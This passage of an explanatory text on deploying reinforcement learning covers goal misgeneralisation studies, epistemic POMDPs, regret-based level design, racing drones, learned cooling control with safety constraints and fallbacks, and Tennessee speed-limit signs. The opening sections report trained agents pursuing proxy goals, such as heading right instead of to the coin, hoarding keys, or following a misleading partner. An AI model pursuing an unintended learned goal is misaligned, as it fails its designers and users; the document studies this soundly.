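If the reward fits two goals equally well, which one the agent learns depends on the network, the algorithm and chance. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that provide more frequent feedback. In their game of keys and chests, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect keys it could never use.

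Parts of the same system can learn different goals. The CoinRun algorithm trained a policy together with a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states at the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall the character could walk through. The character reached the wall in 114 runs and kept moving right in all of them, away from the states the critic valued most. "Move right" therefore describes this policy better than "go to the wall".

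Predicting which goal a policy will learn is difficult. In another maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In their own mazes, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

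Brown and Young trained 108 policies to seek one coloured shape, or one shape and then another in a second stage of training, and tested each policy on 276 pairs of objects. Policies kept goals from the first stage after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, that feature had more influence on the policy's choices, and the policy learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final behaviour substantially. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts such choices from the training history with good accuracy, though only for this kind of maze.

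Most known cases come from experiments that researchers designed to produce them, and Shah and colleagues accept that their examples show little about how common the problem is. However, they found one unplanned case. A policy had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When they substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the policy followed it and did far worse than random movement. The policy received its recent rewards as an input, so it had information throughout that it was going wrong.

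In another of their examples, the policy caused the distribution shift itself. It had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields to destroy them. Monsters were almost always present in the training runs, which lasted 25 steps. In runs of 200 steps, the policy destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Policies trained on runs of 100 steps encountered enough situations without monsters to avoid this.

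### How limited training hides information

CoinRun shows the whole situation on the screen, but the policy lacks the information to determine whether the coin or the right-hand end earns the points. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training has this effect in general. A fully observable task can become partially observable because several versions of the world fit the training data and the policy lacks the information to identify which one it is in. Ghosh et al. call the result an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision process whose hidden part comes from the learner's lack of knowledge.

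One of their examples is a robot that feeds otters in zoos. It can find the otters by reading the zoo's map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better method. In a new zoo the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but nothing in training rewards it for doing so.

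Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The program gets a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has used 20 guesses. The researchers used a standard algorithm to train a program on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label every time. Programs that changed their guess after an error did better on new pictures and equally well on the training pictures.

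Suppose that training leaves a 60% probability that a new picture shows a shirt and a 40% probability that it shows a coat. A policy that always guesses "shirt" finishes at once in 60% of cases and, without a time limit, never finishes in the other 40%. A policy with no memory can do better by guessing at random. If it guesses "shirt" with probability q each time, the average number of guesses is

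0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

because a shirt takes 1/q guesses on average and a coat takes 1/(1 − q). The total is lowest when

q/(1 − q) = √0.6/√0.4

which gives q ≈ 0.55 and about 1.98 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues prove the general rule: a memoryless guesser should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. The gain over simpler kinds of randomness is tiny here, since tossing a fair coin takes 2 guesses, as does guessing "shirt" 60% of the time.

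Memory helps much more. A policy that remembers its errors guesses "shirt" first and "coat" second, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses. Training with a standard algorithm doesn't reward this strategy, because the policy can identify every training picture on its first guess, and what it would do after a mistake then never affects its score.

The best action under uncertainty may not be the best action in any single version of the world. Ghosh and colleagues imagine two equally likely versions and two risky actions. The first action earns 1 point in version A and loses 2 in version B, and the second does the reverse. A policy without memory should take neither and earn nothing, even though one of them would be best in each version. A policy may also need to act randomly in unfamiliar states and decisively in familiar ones, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does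 not always solve the problem.

As a practical approximation, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for departing from their combination. With 200 training levels per game, this method beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. Training on only 50 maze levels left the standard policy worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but the combined policy avoided that decline.

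### Asking which goal is right

In CoinRun, a cautious policy could satisfy both possible goals by collecting the coin and then running to the end. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with an algorithm owned by Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked. The algorithm explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and compared them with its training levels. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "get the coin" and the other "go right". A policy trained on the average of the two reached the coin in 65.4% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard policy.

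The program could also show a person one typical picture for each candidate and ask which showed success. After one answer and 100,000 more training steps, the policy reached the coin in 71.7% of levels.

A single answer was enough to identify the right goal, but the comparison favours the new method because it was trained on levels with moved coins and the standard policy was not. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. The method also has to find the right candidate before anyone can choose it. Shah and colleagues warn that when many goals are plausible, a system that defers to people whenever the candidates disagree may be too cautious to use.

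### Choosing the training levels

Training on more varied levels doesn't require asking anyone questions, but designers have to vary the right feature. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Designers can rarely list every feature that happens to stay fixed in training.

*Domain randomisation* draws the simulator's settings, such as friction, lighting or the position of an object, at random from fixed ranges in each training run. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and a substitute goal required different behaviour. In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent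 this. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

Rare levels have little influence because ordinary training maximises an average. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points out of a possible 1. An algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle on this behaviour. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse scores nothing.

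Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. In this example the regret is 0 where the cheese is in the corner and 1 where it is not. A second program searches for high-regret levels and trains the policy on them, so a mouse that ignores the cheese is soon trained mostly on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The basic theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole level.

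Existing methods only approximate this. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were informative, while domain randomisation failed. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it calculated the best possible return by solving each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. More realistic versions estimated the best return from the highest score so far. In the game of keys and chests, one of these did worse than domain randomisation, apparently because high scores on the informative levels were so rare that its estimates were misleading.

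If no training level was informative, the method worked only when it could edit levels and happened to create one that was. It also assumes that the reward remains correct in unusual levels, which seems a strong assumption given the driving rewards. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that once the policy has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the second program keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible. Learning then stagnates even if the policy could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

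### Domain randomisation on racing drones

Racing drones are a physical test of domain randomisation. The objective is fairly easy to write down (pass through the gates in order, quickly, without crashing), but a simulator cannot reproduce every detail of fast flight. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that an autonomous drone took first place at a major race, ahead of three former human world champions.

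*Deep Drone Racing* (2019) applied domain randomisation to a drone's vision, varying the light, viewpoint, background and appearance of the gates in simulated images. The trained network then worked on a real drone without further adjustment. Swift, described in 2023, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. It won several races on an indoor track, with peak speeds around 22 metres per second. Its developers had trained a correction for errors in the drone's own sensing, using a motion-capture system that tracked the drone with fixed external cameras.

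In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of randomisation. They estimated the physical properties of two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch, and trained policies in simulators built from those estimates. Some policies trained with the exact estimates, and others with each property varied at random by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. Another "general" policy trained over ranges wide enough to include both drones. The table gives averages over three 12-second real flights of the 3-inch drone, and over simulated flights from the same starting points.

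| Training | Reward in simulation | Reward in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 81 | 8 | 6 |
| Varied by up to 10% | 78 | 60 | 39 |
| Varied by up to 20% | 70 | 56 | 35 |
| Varied by up to 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| General policy for both drones | 70 | 49 | 31 |

The policy without randomisation scored best in simulation and worst in reality, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked a policy that could not fly the real course. For the policies tuned to this drone, more randomisation narrowed the sim-to-real gap but made them slower. The version with 10% randomisation did best overall.

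Domain randomisation helped only within the range it covered. In simulation, policies tuned to one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the other, even after training with 30% variation, because the two drones' properties differed too much. The general policy flew both, with simulated crash rates of 5.4% on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger. All the real flights used motion capture for position, so they tested the drone's control, not its vision.

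### The Abu Dhabi races and their failures

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking and gave every team the same drone, which had one forward-facing camera. (An American contest also gave every team the same one-camera drone, without satellite positioning or lidar; see Brejlová, *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*.) *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won in Abu Dhabi. A neural network finds the gates in the camera image, a filter estimates the drone's position, and a small policy trained by reinforcement learning sends commands to the motors 500 times a second.

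MonoRace won the time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It completed two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. There are no recorded times for its opponents in those rounds or for either finalist in the final. Its opponents' mishaps helped it, but the drone was also faster than the recorded human times in the tournament, which range from 19.14 to 24.07 seconds. It reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h.

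Most of its policies had trained with physical properties varied by 40% or more. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30% range around the simulator's standard values, but the drone stayed under control. Faster policies were still less reliable. The slowest succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial succeeded in five of seven.

The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately represent errors in the position estimate. Both crashes of the policy that won the time trial began when the accelerometer reached its 16 g limit in violent turns and gave false readings. The team changed the filter to detect this and use accelerations calculated from a model of the drone instead, and the next three flights succeeded. Electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images on ten recorded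 flights, two of which ended in crashes. The drone could complete the course with half its images corrupted.

The controller receives a single position estimate and trains as if that estimate were perfect. Bahnam and colleagues also had to add a shaping penalty for looking away from the gates, because the vision system is separate from the policy. *SkyDreamer* (2025) uses the same model of drone but trains one system to turn camera images into motor commands, so it has less need for such shaping.

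In *On Your Own* (2025), a human pilot beat an autonomous drone in an arena without external tracking, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60.

MonoRace's vision also depends on rectangular gates, whereas people can adapt to other shapes without practice. MonoRace cannot detect other drones either. This did not matter in the races against people, but in Abu Dhabi it also entered a race with four autonomous drones on the track together. It took off first, flew into a slower drone it was about to lap, and finished third.

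## Cooling two commercial buildings

A cooling plant seems to have a simple objective, which is to use less electricity. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials in which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane let a learned policy run the cooling at two sites. One was a university plant serving several campus buildings, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

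Both sites cool water and pump it around the buildings to absorb heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. A rule-based program normally controls how many machines run and gives each one a setpoint, the value it should hold. The learned system, BCOOLER, took in 50 sensor readings every five minutes and recommended up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of towers in use.

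The reward at each five-minute step was the negative of the energy the plant used. It had no weights to tune and no hints about good technique, so it avoids most of the faults that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. It leaves out the fans inside the buildings, which may use more energy when the water is warmer. More importantly, it leaves out whether the buildings are cooled, so a plant that is switched off earns the highest possible reward, like the energy-only thermostat in the first section.

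### The 83 limits

Luo and colleagues kept comfort and safety out of the reward and wrote them as constraints. There were 59 limits on actions and 24 on later sensor readings. With r_t for minus the energy used at step t, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^T r_T ]

subject to

x ≤ a_t ≤ y at every step t

c(s_t, …, s_Tc) ≤ u

The first condition keeps the action a_t between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. The second keeps c, a function of the states up to a later time Tc, within a limit u. For example, c could be the highest reading from one sensor. Finding the best policy within separately stated limits is called *constrained reinforcement learning*.

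A controller can guarantee that its actions stay within set limits. If a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42 °F, the controller never recommends 43 °F. It can't guarantee that sensor readings stay within their limits, because the water temperature in ten minutes also depends on the weather and on how many people walk into the shopping centre. It has to predict those readings, and the prediction may be wrong.

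The facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong with it. They had never had to list every such situation in advance, in a form a computer could check. One of the limits on a temperature t₁ came out as

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where the other letters stand for sensor readings and for values the managers chose, some of which could change over time.

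The first list contained mistakes. Some limits contradicted each other, which sometimes left no permitted action. The engineers also compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the rule-based program and found that the old program sometimes did sensible things that the new limits forbade. The old program also broke some of the limits on readings. Trane and the DeepMind team spent much time relaxing and correcting the list. They found it as hard to express what they wanted in constraints as the designers of driving systems did in rewards.

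### Why nobody could price a violation

The managers would accept small, occasional violations of the limits on readings. The usual way to express that is a penalty that subtracts λ points from the reward for each unit of violation. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get values for λ.

For example, suppose the supply water should stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), and each degree above that saves 15 kWh an hour because the chillers work less. The manager, who doesn't mind a rare overshoot, suggests a penalty equivalent to 10 kWh per degree per hour. Running two degrees too warm for an hour then saves 30 kWh and incurs a penalty of 20 kWh, a net gain of 10 kWh. The policy will therefore keep the water two degrees too warm all the time.

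A penalty of 20 would stop this, but not on an afternoon when each degree over the limit saves 25 kWh. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent violations in any weather, but the plant would use up to 100 kWh to avoid an hour at a tenth of a degree over the limit, a difference nobody would notice. To choose the right penalty, the manager would need to know how much energy a violation saves in every kind of weather and at every level of demand. Nobody knew that before the trial, and there were 24 such limits.

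An algorithm can also adjust the penalty itself. If J(π) is the expected return, C(π) the expected amount of violation and d the amount allowed, it maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and raises λ while violations exceed d, then lowers it when they fall below. This *Lagrangian* method needs the policy to break limits while λ settles, which is awkward with people in the building. It also controls an average, so bad hours can hide among good ones. In video compression for YouTube, where the limit was on file size, one value of λ did not suit every video. Rawat recounts that DeepMind's engineers replaced it with a contest against the policy's own past results, which compared overshoots of the limit first and picture quality second. The policy exceeded the target size on about 20% of test videos, compared with 64% for the standard encoder.

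### How the controller chose an action

BCOOLER used no penalties. It predicted what each possible action would do and rejected the ones likely to break a limit, in these steps:

1. Once a day, train ten neural networks on the data collected so far. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach.
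2. Every five minutes, generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the 59 limits on actions.
3. For each combination, take the networks' average prediction μ for a limited reading and the standard deviation σ of their ten predictions. Keep the combination only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every upper limit u. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.
4. Among the combinations that remain, usually pick the one with the lowest value of predicted power plus σ. In 5% of decisions, explore instead by favouring low values of predicted power minus σ.
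5. Send the choice to the building's own control software, which can still block or change it.

If step 3 leaves nothing, the rule-based program takes over. The program also takes over if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than the tolerated amount or if someone at Trane or DeepMind switches BCOOLER off, and somebody then has to switch BCOOLER back on by hand.

The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be close together for actions that are common in the data and further apart for rare ones, so σ is a rough measure of how unfamiliar an action is. The example below uses invented figures to show the rule applied to a water temperature that may not exceed 45 °F.

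| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak (°F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | Allowed, scores 405 |
| B | 370 ± 10 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | Rejected, since 45.2 exceeds 45 |
| C | 385 ± 30 | 44.2 ± 0.2 | Allowed, scores 415 |

BCOOLER would normally choose A. Candidate B has the lowest predicted power and its predicted peak is within the limit, but the margin for uncertainty rules it out. When exploring, the controller would favour C, because 385 − 30 is less than 400 − 5. If C turns out well, the next day's networks will predict its results with less uncertainty. The margin on the limits still applies during exploration, which changes only the choice among allowed actions.

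This protection depends on the networks making different errors. If all ten make the same mistake, σ is small and the controller treats the prediction as reliable.

The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding whether to switch a chiller on or off. The plant could not switch a chiller more than once every two hours, so a controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision and left the other settings to the networks. They did not let BCOOLER choose the order in which chillers start, because operators change it only every few weeks.

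### Records in which nothing varied

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant. It had less than a year of records from the rule-based program, which always did the same thing in the same situation, and many settings never changed.

Suppose the program runs one pump when the cooling load L is low and two when it is high. The number of pumps n is then a function of the load, n = g(L), and the energy use in every record is

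E(L, n) = E(L, g(L))

which depends on L alone. A network can predict it perfectly without using n. It has then learned nothing about what a second pump costs, and a controller that relies on it to choose the number of pumps is guessing. The coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun were inseparable for the same reason.

Luo and colleagues found that their early networks predicted energy use well from the state but often ignored the actions completely. Checking predictions against more of the old records could not have revealed the fault, because the actions in those records followed the same rules. Ensemble disagreement might not have revealed it either, since ten networks that all ignore the pumps can make similar predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, finds that researchers in this field rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy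 actually saved.

The team borrowed the unit test from software engineering. An engineer takes one recorded moment, changes a single setting, and checks whether the network's prediction changes as it should. One test starts with the chillers set to 42 °F and checks how predicted energy use changes when they are set half a degree higher or lower. Another reduces the number of running chillers from two to one. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling), predicted energy use should fall, because one chiller uses less energy than two, but at 800 tons it should rise. The team gathered a few dozen such relationships from experts and from careful comparisons within the old records. They came to rely mainly on the average error across these relationships when deciding whether to install a new model.

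The team removed inputs to make the networks use the actions. They kept 50 of the 176 available readings and gave each group of predictions only the readings and settings that plausibly affected it. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

Even then the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team solved this by discarding the rule-based program's records, which were about ten times as numerous as BCOOLER's own, and training only on data that BCOOLER had collected while trying different settings. The networks learned from a few weeks of varied actions what they could not learn from many months of uniform expert operation. This is probably the most useful result for other projects, but the method requires building managers to allow experiments, at about 14 exploratory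 decisions on each day of control. The septic shock case, later on, concerns policies that can learn only from other people's records.

The unit tests cover only relationships that somebody already knows, so they can't detect an error in a combination of settings that nobody has thought about.

### Dirty chillers, drifting sensors and cold weather

A policy can meet unseen states even in ordinary weather, because the plant itself changes. Minerals, dust and biological films build up inside a chiller over months or years and make it less efficient, and its efficiency jumps back up when somebody cleans it. Temperature sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them, which makes their readings jump. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the code that passed BCOOLER's actions to the equipment.

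Daily retraining helps the predictions adjust to such changes, but slowly. After 60 days of alternating control, BCOOLER would have about 8,600 samples of its own. If a technician then cleaned a chiller, the first day's 288 new samples would make up about 3% of the data, and the rest would date from before the cleaning.

BCOOLER coped well with drift in one respect. The supply water had a limit of 45 °F, and at times the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor for that water. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F and saved energy. The old rules did not correct for the difference. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the networks adapted or the rule-based program took over. The correction also depended on the main sensor being accurate.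 If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was above the limit even though the reading was within it.

When the air outside is cold enough, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which is called *free cooling*. This mode has its own settings and limits, and BCOOLER also had to decide when to switch to it. Luo and colleagues had the policy always produce settings for both modes, and the plant used only those that applied. A policy that starts collecting its own data in summer may have no experience of free cooling until autumn.

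### Savings of 9% and 13%

Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based program controlling the cooling on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week over the course of the trial. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the paper introduces the buildings.

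Engineers had tuned the rule-based program while preparing the sites, which made it harder to beat, so BCOOLER's savings over an average plant might be larger. BCOOLER broke the limits on readings about as often as the old program did. This is a fair standard, since both broke limits that turned out to be too tight. But Luo and colleagues used those same limits, some of which they revised during the trials, to infer that occupants were equally comfortable.

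Savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer choices when equipment runs near full capacity. This affects estimates of annual savings, because a plant uses most of its energy at such times. The overall figures weight each group of hours by its length. If they average percentages, a plant that saved 16% of 200 kW and then 4% of 600 kW over equal periods would have a reported saving of 10%, although its energy use fell by only 7%.

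The paper plots savings over time for one trial, during which they grew. More data may have improved the networks, but the engineers were also fixing software, and autumn weather left more room for savings. It is unclear from the trials how much each of these contributed.

They also cannot show which parts of the system mattered. An *ablation*, which means removing one component and measuring the effect, would have required running two versions of BCOOLER for long enough to cover comparable weather, and three months was too short. Nobody knows, for instance, how many violations the uncertainty margin prevented, or whether the hand-written chiller rules produced much of the saving. Neither trial covered a full year. The paper concludes that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, but does not report what the engineering cost.

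### Whether Google's data centres count

The trials grew out of a better-known project. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled cooling in several Google data centres. It replaced a 2016 version that only recommended actions, which the operators found too laborious to carry out. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and chose the most efficient of those that met the safety limits. A local controller then checked the choice again. Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These savings were measured against the centres' own past performance, which is a weaker design than alternating days.

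Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning" for Google's data centre cooling, though people often cite it as a triumph of the method. Rawat counts the two Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but will not count Google's data centres unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller was not *model predictive control*. In that older method, the controller uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again with fresh measurements.

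Google's uses of the terms "model-predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" overlap. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that controls the temperature and airflow on a server floor. Despite the title, Lu and colleagues call it an application of reinforcement learning "in the wild", because it learned its model by acting on the real equipment for a few hours.

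The best evidence on the data-centre system comes from Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, who call BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar to" the one used there. They class BCOOLER as reinforcement learning because it repeatedly estimates how well its current behaviour works, improves on it, and learns from the new data. If the data-centre system did the same, it should count too, and not knowing whether it did is a poor reason to classify two such similar designs differently.

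Still, "similar" is not a full description, and Rawat's caution about the missing details is reasonable. The risk is about the same under either label, since either kind of controller will choose badly if its model is wrong about the effects of actions it has rarely tried.

### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past records and let it control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large video-sharing website's data centre in China. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the policy cut the units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14% to 21% without exceeding the temperature limit.

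Unlike Luo and colleagues, they put safety into the reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, with temperature T and limit ρ, the reward loses

β ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

The logarithm is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at three degrees above it, so the penalty starts gently and then grows almost in proportion to the excess. The researchers set each weight so that all the terms had a similar average size in the past records, which meant nobody had to decide directly how heavily to penalise overheating. They then multiplied β by 5 and by 10 on a small test installation with 22 servers. The temperature stayed within the limit each time, and energy use barely changed.

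Penalties can therefore work, at least where one kind of temperature dominates and saving energy doesn't conflict much with controlling it. Zhan and colleagues did not try a lower penalty weight, at which the penalty would be expected to fail. Two other learning algorithms on the same test installation used less energy but let the air get too warm.

The highest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing a few days in October and November with two days in May. In a better-matched test, the policy ran for two weeks and the standard controllers ran for the next two. The policy was more efficient at every server load. The efficiency measure leaves out the plant that chills the water, but the plant's pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over.

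Evidence from homes is thinner. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, knew of only 43 days of published residential tests before their own. They ran each method for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Reinforcement learning saved 22% on energy and predictive control saved 20%. But the house was slightly less comfortable under reinforcement learning, and predictive control did better once the researchers adjusted for that.

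Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on real buildings and judged that 71% used test methods that may give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings in commercial buildings averaged 13%. The results of the Trane trials look ordinary by comparison, which makes them more believable. Only 13 of the papers reported or discussed the costs of installing and running the systems. Neither model predictive control nor reinforcement learning was widely used in the industry.

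Predictive control seems to be ahead commercially. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) reports that a few controls companies have begun to include it in their products, though building owners still struggle to tell whether the savings justify the cost. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes the two companies' trial of a system they hope to sell, which predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match. Trust is another obstacle for learned policies. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to rely on an optimiser they cannot inspect.

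## Setting speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

A learned policy has chosen speed limits day and night on Interstate 24 near Nashville since 8 March 2024. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed it for the Tennessee Department of Transportation, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. It covers a 17-mile stretch with 67 overhead signs, about one every half mile in each direction. Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign. Drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket.

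The system still appears to be in use at the end of 2026, but the last direct confirmation is from July 2025. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), the Tennessee Department of Transportation's own evaluation, lists it as in full-time use. The department's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page describes the wider traffic-management system as running.

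### Three reward terms

The department wanted fewer crashes, more reliable journeys and better traffic flow. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, turned this into a reward with three terms, which each sign receives at every step:

| Term | What it should produce | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The lowest limit inside a jam | −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30 | 0.2 |
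| Safety | Limits that fall gradually before a jam | A bonus for steps of at most 10 mph between signs; −4 for a 20 mph drop, −6 for 30 and −8 for 40 | 0.3 |
| Mobility | High limits on a clear road | From 0 in standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph | 0.5 |

The mobility term is (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the measured traffic speed in mph, capped at 70. At 35 mph it gives 0.38 points.

Mobility has the largest weight but not the most influence, because the unweighted terms differ in size. A sign that shows 50 inside a jam loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for adaptability, while the mobility term adds at most 0.5. A search over possible values produced the weights.

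None of the three reward terms counts crashes. The adaptability and safety terms score what the signs show, so Knox and colleagues would probably class them as reward shaping. An earlier version of the reward had two overlapping terms for gradual slowing, and the team removed one as redundant.

The mobility term gives the policy little incentive to lower a limit. In the simulator, variable limits could not improve traffic flow, and queues were shortest when every sign stayed at 70 mph. In the main test, the longest queue was about 30% longer under the learned policy than with no control, and 50% longer under the rule-based program then in use on the road. Both methods made traffic slow more smoothly, cutting a measure of speed differences along the road by more than half, but they added some delay.

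### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

Zhang and colleagues trained eight speed-limit signs on seven simulated miles of the westbound road, upstream of a busy slip road. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the motorway, enough to cause a jam. In the second hour, half as many entered and the jam cleared. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would deliberately obey the signs, though those drivers also slow the cars behind them. Training took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

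All the signs use the same network, so the team could add more signs without retraining it. Each sign's state consists of five numbers: the traffic speed and *occupancy* (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) at its own location and at the next sensor upstream, plus the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream (further along in the direction of travel). The program starts with the last sign drivers will reach and works backwards, so that each limit can prepare drivers for the next one.

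The team then tested the policy on 17 simulated miles with 34 signs, two bottlenecks and 5% compliance, and on simpler traffic with 50% and 100% compliance. Next, the team fed the policy live sensor data but did not let it change the signs. On 8 January 2024, a crash caused a jam at about 9:10 a.m., and the policy chose sensibly lower limits, although it had not been trained on crashes. Two months later, it began controlling the signs.

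The team originally planned to develop the system with data from the new signs and sensors, but Castro and Barbour explain that construction delays forced the team to start with a simulator. They also say that the system now learns from real-world data, whereas the Vanderbilt papers describe a policy trained only in simulation. The developers had tested 16 software releases by December 2024. A public log of such changes, like the Reward Reports discussed in the section on legal rules, would show whether the policy itself had changed.

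### Four rules outside the policy

The policy's choice passes through a mask and three safety guards before it reaches a sign.

**Steps of at most 10 mph.** A federal manual on road signs says that limits warning of slower traffic may fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. The reward encouraged this, but in simulation the policy still broke the rule up to about twice in an average three-hour run. The team therefore added *action masking*, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If a′ is the limit on the next sign downstream, the forbidden set is

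{ a : a > a′ + 10 }

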